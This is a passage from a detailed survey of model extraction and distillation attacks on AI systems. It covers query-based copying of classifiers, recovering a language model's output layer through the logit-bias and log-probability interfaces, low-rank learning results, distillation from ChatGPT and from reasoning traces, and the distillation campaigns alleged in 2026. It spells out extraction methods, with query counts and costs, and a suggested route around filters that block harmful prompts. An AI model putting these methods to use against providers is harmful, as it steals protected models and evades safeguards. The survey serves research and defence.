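| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 5,020 queries | 430 | Missed | None |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 5,020 queries | 430 | 440 | 0.1%, leaving out photo sequences |

The table gives the number of queries before the alarm. Detection was fast, but the copier already had a partly accurate surrogate by then. In the random-direction attack on digits, the surrogate's agreement score was 82.9% after 100 natural images, before the copier sent any synthetic ones. On traffic signs it was only 32.0%.

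False alarms are the other difficulty. The higher threshold for traffic signs caught the attack that the lower one missed, but it also raised many alarms over ordinary sequences of photographs taken as a car approaches a sign. The 0.1% rate applies to each block of 50 queries, so if false alarms are independent, an honest client who sends 6,000 queries has about an 11% chance of setting off at least one.

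Similarly, stateful defences record recent queries and flag new ones that are too close to them, usually to stop attackers from searching for adversarial examples. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda et al. prove upper limits on how often a general class of these detectors can catch an attack at a given rate of false alarms. Their analysis covers black-box attacks in general, not extraction in particular.

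### When the copier's queries look ordinary

If a copier and an honest customer draw their queries from the same distribution and send the same number, any detector that uses only the queries will flag both equally often. If the distributions differ, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the two streams of queries. For example, at a distance of 0.05 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector catches at most 6% of copiers.

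What remains is a limit on the number of answers. *OML* (2024), which studies how owners can distribute models and still control their use, proves that no scheme is perfectly secure against a copier with unlimited queries and computing power. It also shows that a provider who wants to keep a copier's error above ε must allow fewer than

N = c · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

answers, where d measures the complexity of the model, δ is a failure probability and c is a constant. With d = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 10,300 · c answers, and an honest customer may well need more.

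Staying below this cap is necessary but not enough to make a model safe. The formula leaves out what the copier already has, such as the unlabelled images that let the MixMatch attack succeed with very few labels. For a simple target of a known type, the earlier bound for random examples is also lower, because it grows roughly with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

A detector can still be useful if it forces copiers to send ordinary inputs, because they then lose the advantage of choosing their queries. That advantage is large when the target is a simple linear classifier, but small when it classifies photographs, because natural photographs are usually the best queries for it.

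Even this guarantee depends on the detector recognising chosen queries. In the secret-string example, each query on its own is a perfectly random string, and only pairs that differ in one bit are suspicious. If a copier could hide such relations from every efficient test, as encryption hides the content of a message, the detector would guarantee nothing and the provider would have to rely on the cap.

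### Watermarks

A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to prove it afterwards. High agreement between two models is poor evidence of copying on its own, so the provider can watermark its answers with errors that an independently trained model is unlikely to share. In one version, the provider returns deliberately wrong labels for a few secretly chosen queries and keeps a list of them. If it later suspects that a model is a copy, it sends that model the same queries and counts how many of the wrong labels come back.

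Suppose there are 50 marked inputs, and an independent model has a 2% chance of giving the marked label for each. If the suspected model gives the marked label for 20 of them, the probability of this happening by chance is less than one in 10^20. This figure assumes that the 50 answers are independent and that the 2% is right, so the provider should measure that rate on models known not to be copies.

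The test works only if the surrogate has learned the marks. Surrogates often fail to fit all their training answers, and may not learn a few odd labels among thousands. More marks would make the test stronger, but each one is a wrong answer that an honest customer might receive. The provider also needs to query the suspected model, which it can't do if the copier only uses it privately.

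## What can be calculated about a language model from its API?

The attacks that calculate a ReLU network's weights start at the first layer and change the input in tiny steps. This doesn't work on a language model, which accepts only tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. But the model's last layer is linear, so a copier who can see enough of its output scores can calculate that layer from them.

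A language model takes a prompt and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. All layers except the last turn the prompt into a list of d numbers, the hidden state h. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to get the logits:

z = W · h

W has one row of d numbers for each vocabulary item. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32,000 vocabulary items and d = 4,096. Each of its logit vectors has 32,000 entries, but 4,096 numbers determine all of them. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck, and for years they studied it as a limit on what a model can express. In March 2024, two groups independently showed that people can also use it to learn facts about a model behind an API.

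### Five tokens and two dimensions

Suppose a model has five vocabulary items and d = 2. The copier sees the logits for three prompts, but not W or the prompts' hidden states, which are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1).

| Token | Row of W (hidden) | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| milk | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| cup | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| hot | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
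| cold | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | −3 |

The third column of logits is the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, because its hidden state is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The rank of the table is the largest number of columns of which none is a combination of the others. It stays at 2 as more prompts are added, so the copier knows that d = 2.

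The copier can now also save queries. If a new prompt gives "tea" and "milk" a logit of 5 each, its column must be twice the first plus the second. The other three logits are then 10, 5 and 0, so the copier doesn't need to ask for them.

The first two columns also serve as a version of W, with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (0, 5) and (1, −2). This is the real W multiplied by an invertible 2 × 2 matrix G, whose columns are the hidden states of the first two prompts. The copier can't find G, because the logits stay the same if the model uses W·G as its last layer and G⁻¹h as its hidden state:

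(W · G) · (G⁻¹ · h) = W · h

The copier's version of W preserves some relations between tokens, such as the row for "cup" being the sum of the rows for "tea" and "milk", but not lengths and angles. For example, the rows for "tea" and "milk" are at right angles in W but not in the copier's version.

With real models, rounding errors make every new column slightly independent of the others. The copier therefore calculates the table's singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction, and looks for where they suddenly drop. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on six open models. They found d exactly or to within 1 for five of them, including 8,192 for LLaMA 65B. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because that model uses only 757 directions at the default precision. Once aligned with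 the real W, the versions they recovered had typical errors of 0.00003 to 0.0006 per weight, compared with about 0.02 for randomly initialised weights.

### Getting the logits out of the interface

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned complete logit vectors. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a number of their choice, the logit bias, to the logits of particular tokens before the softmax. Customers were meant to use the bias to encourage or block certain words, but a copier could also use it to push any token into the top five.

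In the toy model, "cup" has the highest logit for prompt 1, and the copier wants to know about "hot". With a bias of 10 on "hot", the returned log-probability of "hot" is 7 above that of "cup". Subtracting the bias gives −3, so the logit of "hot" is 3 below that of "cup". In general, for a token i, a reference token R, a bias B and returned log-probabilities y,

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

(The printed formula has the sign of B reversed.) This gives only the differences between logits, so each logit vector is known only up to an added constant. The copier subtracts each vector's average, because the unknown constants could otherwise add a dimension to the rank.

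The reference token takes one of the five places, so each query gives four logits. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt, and at d = 4,096 the copier needs at least 4,096 prompts, or about 100 million queries, to get W. Finding d alone takes a little over 4 million queries, because the logits of slightly more than d tokens are enough.

Stricter interfaces make the attack take more queries but don't necessarily stop it. Suppose the service returns only the top token's log-probability and allows no bias except −1. If another token has a probability of 0.10, lowering its logit by 1 raises the top token's probability from 0.60 to about 0.64, and the copier can calculate the 0.10 from that increase. If the service returns no log-probabilities, the copier can find the bias at which a token only just becomes the top choice. The best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per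 logit instead of a quarter of a query, and was somewhat less precise.

### OpenAI's models in early 2024

Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to attack five of the models available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden dimension d | Cost of finding d | Cost of finding W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
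| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The log-probabilities also indicated that ada and babbage use LayerNorm, a common way of rescaling the hidden state. Subtracting the average logit vector over all prompts reduced the rank by one for both models, which happens with LayerNorm but not with its main alternative.

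Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published an estimate for a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 next-token distributions in February 2024. This was difficult because the service could return slightly different answers to the same query, perhaps from copies of the model on different hardware. They told these answers apart by the gap between the two highest log-probabilities.

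The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, which supports only an upper limit of about 4,650 on d. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that d was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would have inflated the rank. The first reason is fairly weak, since babbage-002 has a dimension of 1,536.

The method may also have legitimate uses, because the set of logit vectors that a model can produce works as a signature. In one test, an output from a training checkpoint of a small open model, Pythia-70m, matched that checkpoint but not the one before or after it. A customer could use this to detect an unannounced update. If the outputs change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. The signature could also expose a company that sells access to someone else's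 open model, although the company could hide this with slight fine-tuning.

### How providers reacted

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected providers before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already blocked a cheaper method in 2023, when it stopped customers from requesting log-probabilities for every token of their own prompt. Carlini and colleagues suggested refusing queries that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities, since having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. They also showed that an owner can add fake dimensions by putting random noise in some extra, barely noticeable directions, which made GPT-2 Small look like a model with d = 1,024.

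Removing the logit bias would be the most effective change to the interface. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete outputs without logit bias, though Carlini and colleagues suspected that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might also leak logits. The prices in the table are historical, and the first three models were already deprecated when the paper appeared.

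Interfaces still return some scores. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the top 20 logits as information that a standard API exposes. Without a bias, those are far too few for the rank calculation, because each new prompt adds only 20 equations but thousands of unknowns, the entries of its hidden state. However, the paper reports that classifiers trained on these logits predicted attributes of the input that the user had not asked about better than chance, in some cases after training on only 100 examples.

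### Learning the whole distribution

The output layer is a small part of a language model. In LLaMA 7B, it has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. A copier might instead ignore the weights and try to learn the probability the model assigns to every possible text. Liu and Moitra (2024) prove in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* that this is possible for a class of language models.

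The copier makes conditional queries. It sends the beginning of a text, called a history, and receives one continuation, called a future, sampled from the target's distribution. It receives no probabilities. The assumption is about the rank of a table with a column for every history of a given length and a row for every future. Each cell contains the probability of that future after that history. The model has rank S if the table's rank is at most S for every history length.

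A hidden Markov model, the classic simple model of text, satisfies this. It moves at random between S hidden states and emits a token at each step. Take S = 2. If a history leaves the model in state 1 with probability α, the probability of any future is

α · P₁(future) + (1 − α) · P₂(future)

where P₁ and P₂ are the distributions of futures from each state. There may be billions of histories, but every column is a mixture of the same two.

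Liu and Moitra prove that a copier can learn any distribution of rank S using a number of queries and a computing time polynomial in S, the vocabulary size, the text length and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the surrogate's distribution is within η of the target's in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any event. The surrogate can then generate text without further queries. An earlier result by Kakade and others required an extra condition that some of these models don't meet. The copier must be able to choose histories, because hidden Markov models can encode the noisy secret-string problem, which is hard without chosen queries.

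For each position in the text, the algorithm finds a small set of basis histories whose columns can be combined to give every other history's column. Suppose the current text is equivalent to 0.7 of basis history 1 plus 0.3 of basis history 2, and that "rain" comes next with probability 0.2 after the first and 0.9 after the second. The surrogate gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. If it then picks "rain", the weights become 0.14/0.41 ≈ 0.34 and 0.27/0.41 ≈ 0.66. These weights apply to the basis histories with "rain" added, and the surrogate rewrites each of those as a combination of the next position's basis histories.

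Each rewriting introduces a small error, and these errors could compound over a long text. To prevent this, the surrogate also replaces its estimate at every step with the closest one its basis allows, which it finds by solving an optimisation problem. Liu and Moitra define closeness by KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, because choosing the closest estimate this way does not amplify earlier errors.

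### Do real models have low rank?

Modern language models don't satisfy the low-rank assumption, because the likely futures of different histories hardly overlap (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*). For example, almost no passage that could plausibly continue a recipe could also continue a court ruling. In a matrix of probabilities with a column for each history and a row for each future, the columns therefore have almost no sizeable entries in the same rows. No column is a combination of the others, so the rank is about as large as the number of histories.

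The table can contain logits instead of probabilities. Each row is then a history, and each column is a future paired with a possible next token. The entry is that token's logit after the history and the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Unlike in the table of probabilities, the entries are informative even when the future would never follow the history. For example, one can append half a sentence from a court ruling to a recipe and get the logits for the next token.

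For the empty future, this is the table from the first half of this section, and its rank is at most d. The softmax bottleneck doesn't guarantee a low rank for longer futures, because each future leads to new hidden states and could add as many as d dimensions. Whether the rank stays low therefore has to be measured.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built such tables for a range of open models, with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. To save memory, they kept only 50 next tokens per future. The singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the i-th proportional to

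i^(−α)

For OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, α was about 0.536. When α is above 1/2, some fixed rank is enough for any chosen accuracy, however large the table, but when α is below 1/2, the rank has to grow in proportion to the table. An untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.374, so the structure comes from training, and it appeared early in training.

An α of 0.536 is only just above the threshold, so "a fixed rank" can still be enormous. If the power law held exactly for an unlimited table, a rank of roughly 9,000 would account for half of the sum of its squared entries, and accounting for 90% would take a rank of about 40 trillion. The next-token probabilities may be easier to approximate than this suggests. Golowich and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the model and its low-rank approximation. It too fell as a power law, and the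 rate stayed much the same when they enlarged the table.

### What a copier can do with approximate rank

If each row of the table is close to a weighted sum of other rows, a copier can predict the response to one prompt from the responses to others. Golowich and colleagues tested this on OLMo-1b with 50 prompts from Wikipedia text. They expressed each prompt as a weighted sum of other histories, then generated 15 tokens by querying the model only on those histories and combining the logits with the same weights. The result was closer to the model's real distribution than the output of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model with a shortened context. This was still true when they shuffled the tokens of the other histories into nonsense.

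They suggest that someone could use this method to get past a filter that blocks harmful prompts. But in the experiment, finding the weights required querying the model on the blocked prompt itself, followed by various futures. They expect that a different model could supply the weights, since the relations between histories overlap considerably across models, but they didn't test this. The method also queries the target at every step, so it doesn't produce a copy.

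The December 2025 paper on provable learning does describe a way to produce one. Its copier makes logit queries, which return the logits of all possible next tokens after any text. Sampled continuations would not be enough, because they rarely include improbable tokens, whose logits can matter when the copier adds and subtracts rows. The algorithm keeps a list of basis histories and a list of test futures. It tries to reproduce the target's logits along texts drawn from the target, and adds a future to the second list whenever its logits for that future differ from the target's. Each addition reveals a new dimension, so a target of logit rank d allows only about d additions per position, up to logarithmic factors.

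Golowich and colleagues prove that querying a target model can produce a distribution close to the target's in polynomial time, provided a low-rank table approximates the target's logits well enough on average. They call it the first such guarantee for a class that plausibly includes modern language models. The condition is much stronger than their own measurements support. The proof requires the average error to fall as 1/d^C, where d is the table's rank and C is some large constant, but on OLMo2-1b it fell as about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, the error falls by a little over a third between rank 5 and rank 500, the range they measured, and halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank.

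They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable but clumsy text, such as a story about an upset baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

### The layers underneath

A surrogate learned in this way would not reveal the target's architecture. In the October paper, Golowich and colleagues prove that a model has logit rank d exactly when a much simpler machine can generate the same distribution. This machine keeps d numbers as its state, multiplies them by a matrix that depends on the last token, and calculates the next token's logits from the result. It has no attention or stack of layers, so even a perfect copy of the distribution would not show how the original computes it.

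Knowing the output layer helps the copier only slightly in recovering the rest of the model. Once the copier has its version of W, it can solve for the final hidden state behind any complete logit vector, up to the unknown matrix G, but it still doesn't have the function that computes that state from the prompt. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their attack to earlier layers, because those layers are non-linear. The methods for ReLU networks don't help either, since they can't handle attention or normalisation.

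The hidden dimension gives little information about those layers. Most known models with d = 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, but Finlayson and colleagues note that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, could have many more.

The copier may eventually be able to find G too. Providers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and Carlini and colleagues point out that probably only one choice of G would turn the copier's matrix into numbers that fit such a format. Finding that G is NP-hard in general, though perhaps not for every model. It would give the copier the exact output layer, but none of the attention or feed-forward weights beneath it.

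## How much of a language model's ability passes to a model trained on its outputs?

A copier who can't calculate the layers beneath a target language model's output layer can still train a surrogate on the target's text. They usually start from a public language model, called the base model, which can already read and write, so the target's text only has to supply what the base model lacks. This reduces the text and training needed, but makes it hard to tell how much of the surrogate's ability came from the target.

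### Copying BERT with nonsense

An early test, *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019), used BERT, a language model that Google had released publicly. The targets were versions of BERT fine-tuned (trained further) for a single task. The copier had none of the task's data and fine-tuned its own BERT on the target's answers to made-up queries. Some queries were random words from Wikipedia, and others used real Wikipedia sentences. When the task was to find an answer in a paragraph, the copier made nonsense questions, even for real paragraphs, by picking random words from the paragraph, putting a word such as "what" in front and adding a question mark.

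| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target's accuracy | Surrogate: random words | Surrogate: Wikipedia text | Fidelity with Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Finding an answer in a paragraph | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
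| Yes/no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| Yes/no questions, more queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | Not reported | 72.7% | 84.7% |

(The third row gives F1 scores, which measure how many words two answers share. On the yes/no task, always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%.)

Random noise had not worked for Papernot and colleagues, who trained their image surrogates from scratch. To test how much pretraining mattered, Krishna and colleagues also trained a question-answering network without a pretrained language model. It scored 79.5 when trained on the target's answers to real questions and 58.9 when trained on its answers to nonsense questions about Wikipedia text, a drop of about 21 points compared with 4.5 for BERT. Using a better base model helped the copier more than matching the target's architecture. XLNet, a stronger base model than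 BERT, reached 89.2 with the same nonsense questions, within 1.4 points of the target.

The surrogates were less impressive as copies of the target. The paragraph surrogate's answers had an F1 of only 59.2 against the target's on new nonsense questions of the kind used to train it. But Krishna and colleagues also trained five versions of the target that differed only in their random seeds, and these agreed with one another even less on such questions, at 53.0. Most of the disagreement is probably due to chance, as with the image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Questions on which the five versions agreed made much better training data, although people could make little sense of them. Three annotators matched the models' answers 23% of the time, compared with 77% on real questions.

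### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

Each BERT surrogate had to learn only one narrow task. By 2023, developers were fine-tuning small open models on conversations with ChatGPT and claiming to have nearly matched it at everything. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. They collected this text from websites and chat servers where people had posted their conversations, so they didn't need to query ChatGPT.

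About 70 crowd workers compared the surrogates' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best surrogate's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. On tests with known correct answers, the same training did not improve the models' scores and sometimes lowered them. The table shows the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

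| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 question-answer pairs like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

The surrogates learned mostly style from the broad conversations. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, the surrogate 81%, and a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for the surrogate. In one example about machine-learning algorithms, the surrogate's answer had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but was completely wrong.

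Six thousand examples aimed at the test (last row of the table) closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger base model and ChatGPT, while a far larger set of general conversations widened the gap. Gudibande and colleagues therefore distinguish local imitation of one skill, which works, from broad imitation of everything, which they thought would need an enormous and far more varied data set. They also found that a larger base model helped much more than additional ChatGPT text. In their view, knowledge comes from pretraining, and a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly changes how the model presents that knowledge. They left open whether a copier could do better by choosing queries more cleverly, or by using the target to grade the surrogate's answers instead of to write training text.

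### Learning from worked reasoning

Since then, developers have trained models to write out a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before answering. This gives a student much more to learn from, because the answer to a maths problem may be a single number, while the trace contains the method, the intermediate results and the checks that caught a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) says that training students on long traces is widely used and often improves performance substantially. The traces come from models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from those that score well.

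These gains overturn the conclusion that imitation passes on little more than style, at least for reasoning, but they are consistent with the explanation behind it. Maths and programming are narrow skills compared with everything ChatGPT could do, so traces about them are closer to the 6,000 targeted questions than to the general conversations. Today's base models also have far more knowledge than those of 2023. Training on traces can teach such a model to combine knowledge it already has, but worked algebra problems won't supply unrelated facts it lacks, such as who played a part in a television series.

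OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of how much the reasoning traces themselves add to a student's cyber capabilities. The company was concerned that a student trained on harmless coding and defensive security work might pick up skills that are also useful for attacks. OpenAI started each training run from the same pretrained student. In one version, the student learned from the teacher's final responses, tool use and reasoning summaries, which are what a customer normally sees. In the other, it received the exact reasoning traces.

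After fine-tuning, the student trained on the teacher's exact traces generally did better on cyber benchmarks than the student trained on summaries. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), after both students were trained further with reinforcement learning, the student with exact traces was ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested. With less computing, the student trained on summaries did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions the first result but omits the second.

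OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities, but given the reversal, the results support only a fairly cautious version of this claim. Both students had a teacher, so the comparison measures what exact traces add to the visible output, not the total ability transferred. If a student can do better without the traces at ordinary budgets, the visible output may already contain most of what a rival needs.

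### Letting the student write and the teacher score

Training on a teacher's text can also make a student worse. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* reports that several students trained on other models' responses to everyday instructions often did worse on other tests. The paper's tentative explanation is that the student has to reason in an unfamiliar style that it is bad at using. The damage seems shallow, because a little training on unrelated data to restore the original style recovered most of the lost performance.

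Fixed text has another weakness. It teaches the student how to continue the teacher's sentences, but in use the student has to continue its own, including its mistakes. DAgger solved this problem for driving policies by having the target label the states that the surrogate reached. On-policy distillation does much the same with language:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates, for every token, the probability it would have given that token after the preceding text.
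3. Each token receives the score ln(p_teacher / p_student).
4. The student's weights change so that tokens with positive scores become more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Suppose the student has written "17 × 6 =" and gives "102" and "92" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.98 and 0.02. If the student writes "102", the token scores ln(0.98/0.5) = 0.67. If it writes "92", the token scores ln(0.02/0.5) = −3.22, so the mistake lowers the average score by much more than the correct answer raises it. The average is −1.27. Its negative is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, which is zero when their probabilities are equal.

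The two methods use computing time differently. With fixed text, the teacher generates each answer once, and any number of students can reuse it. With on-policy distillation, old answers stop being representative as the student changes, so the student has to keep generating new ones and the teacher has to keep scoring them. Scoring is faster than generating, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but must generate them one after another. The teacher scores every token, so a 1,000-token answer gives the student 1,000 scores to learn from, compared with one from reinforcement learning that checks only the final result.

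On-policy training should do less damage to the student's own way of reasoning, because the student trains on text it wrote itself. But it is a poor way to introduce entirely new steps. If the student gives the right step a probability of one in a million, it will almost never write that step, so the teacher's feedback will almost never reinforce it. Fixed text can include the step however unlikely the student is to write it. It makes sense, then, to train first on fixed text and afterwards on the student's own attempts.

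This procedure needs the target's probabilities for text that the copier supplies, so copiers can rarely use it on a closed model through an API. OpenAI stopped returning those probabilities in 2023. The method mainly suits owners who distil their own models and anyone whose teacher has public weights. The nearest substitute is to have the target grade whole answers. Anthropic says in its February 2026 post that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric for reinforcement learning. Gudibande and colleagues had not tested this use of a target.

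### The campaigns alleged in 2026

OpenAI warned US lawmakers in a memo on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its models and those of other laboratories (The Deep View, *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, 2026). Anthropic followed on 23 February with its allegations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and broke the 16 million exchanges down by company.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | Skills targeted | What Anthropic bases the attribution on |
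|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | Request data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Tool use, coding, data analysis, vision | Request data matching senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, timing of product plans |

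DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for by far the smallest part. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it is highly confident in all three attributions and that, in some cases, other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. Its post describes the evidence but doesn't reproduce it, so outsiders can't check it.

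In testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee, Toner (2026) said that Google had also reported distillation attempts by Chinese companies, and that all three American companies considered such distillation a breach of their terms of service.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. It says that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because that figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

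Some of the advisory's dates conflict. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek might have used GPT-5 to train later versions of its models, but that would have been after the stated period. The campaigns may still have happened, but the conflict is a reason not to rely on the advisory for which model contributed to which.

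On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began in the first week of July. The operators had not broken OpenAI's encryption or accessed stored conversations. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the traffic peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, and that OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It says the attempts were "not necessarily successful". Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI eventually found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts.

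OpenAI attributes a core group of these users to people associated with Moonshot but isn't sure that all the operators belonged to one group. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July, eight days before the peak, so most of the reported requests came too late to help train the released version.

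The same month, Anthropic published another report on Moonshot. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude within ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which a provider would hardly notice if it looked at each account separately.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. Moonshot's denial came before the September reports, so it doesn't address them. China's government has publicly rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*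 (2026).

### What outsiders have been able to check

The companies and agencies making these accusations have commercial or political reasons to do so. Anthropic, for example, uses its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips. One independent test supports part of the case against Moonshot. Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk had samples of hidden reasoning from closed models. They put 90 questions to several open-weight models, gave each the first few words of a closed model's reasoning and compared how it continued. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reports that, for certain prompts, the continuations from Moonshot's Kimi K3 were strikingly similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

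Two good models often agree, so Kimi K3's similarity to Claude would prove little on its own. But a DeepSeek model and Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, did not show the same resemblance, so it is not something that any capable open model would show. Still, the researchers say that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi K3 might, for instance, have learned from copies of Claude's reasoning that other people had collected. The test also did not measure how much any distillation improved Kimi K3.

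How much ability passes to the student model is the hardest thing to establish. Just Security notes that the benefit of a given campaign is difficult to measure from outside, and probably depends on the skill targeted, the student's architecture and what the laboratory can do with the data. Measuring it properly would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the target's outputs and one without, which only the accused companies could do for their own models.

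If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they would total 13 billion tokens, almost 90 times the largest data set that Gudibande and colleagues used. That is little compared with the trillions of tokens that current base models are pretrained on, but it is plenty for teaching a few skills. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that developers can target particular skills through what they ask and how often. Anthropic's list of targets, mostly coding and tool use, fits local imitation much better than an attempt to copy all of Claude. It is therefore plausible that distillation helped the accused companies with such skills, but the agencies' claim that it forms the core of the companies' development goes well beyond what outsiders can confirm.

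American developers also train on other models' outputs. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation an industry standard and the use of closed APIs for it a grey area. Its author helped the research institute Ai2 build its Olmo models, which learned from both open and closed models. He says Nvidia's latest Nemotron models were distilled largely from Chinese open-weight models. Training on another model's outputs therefore doesn't by itself show that a company can't develop its own models.

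Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for AI safety, warns that a distilled model acquires the target's abilities without its safeguards, as do Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2023, however, Gudibande and colleagues found that their surrogates became less toxic the more ChatGPT text they were trained on, because they also learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. These findings and the warnings can both be true, since a surrogate learns refusals only if its training text contains some, and someone who copies a model by collecting working code has little reason to keep them.

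### Making outputs less useful to a copier

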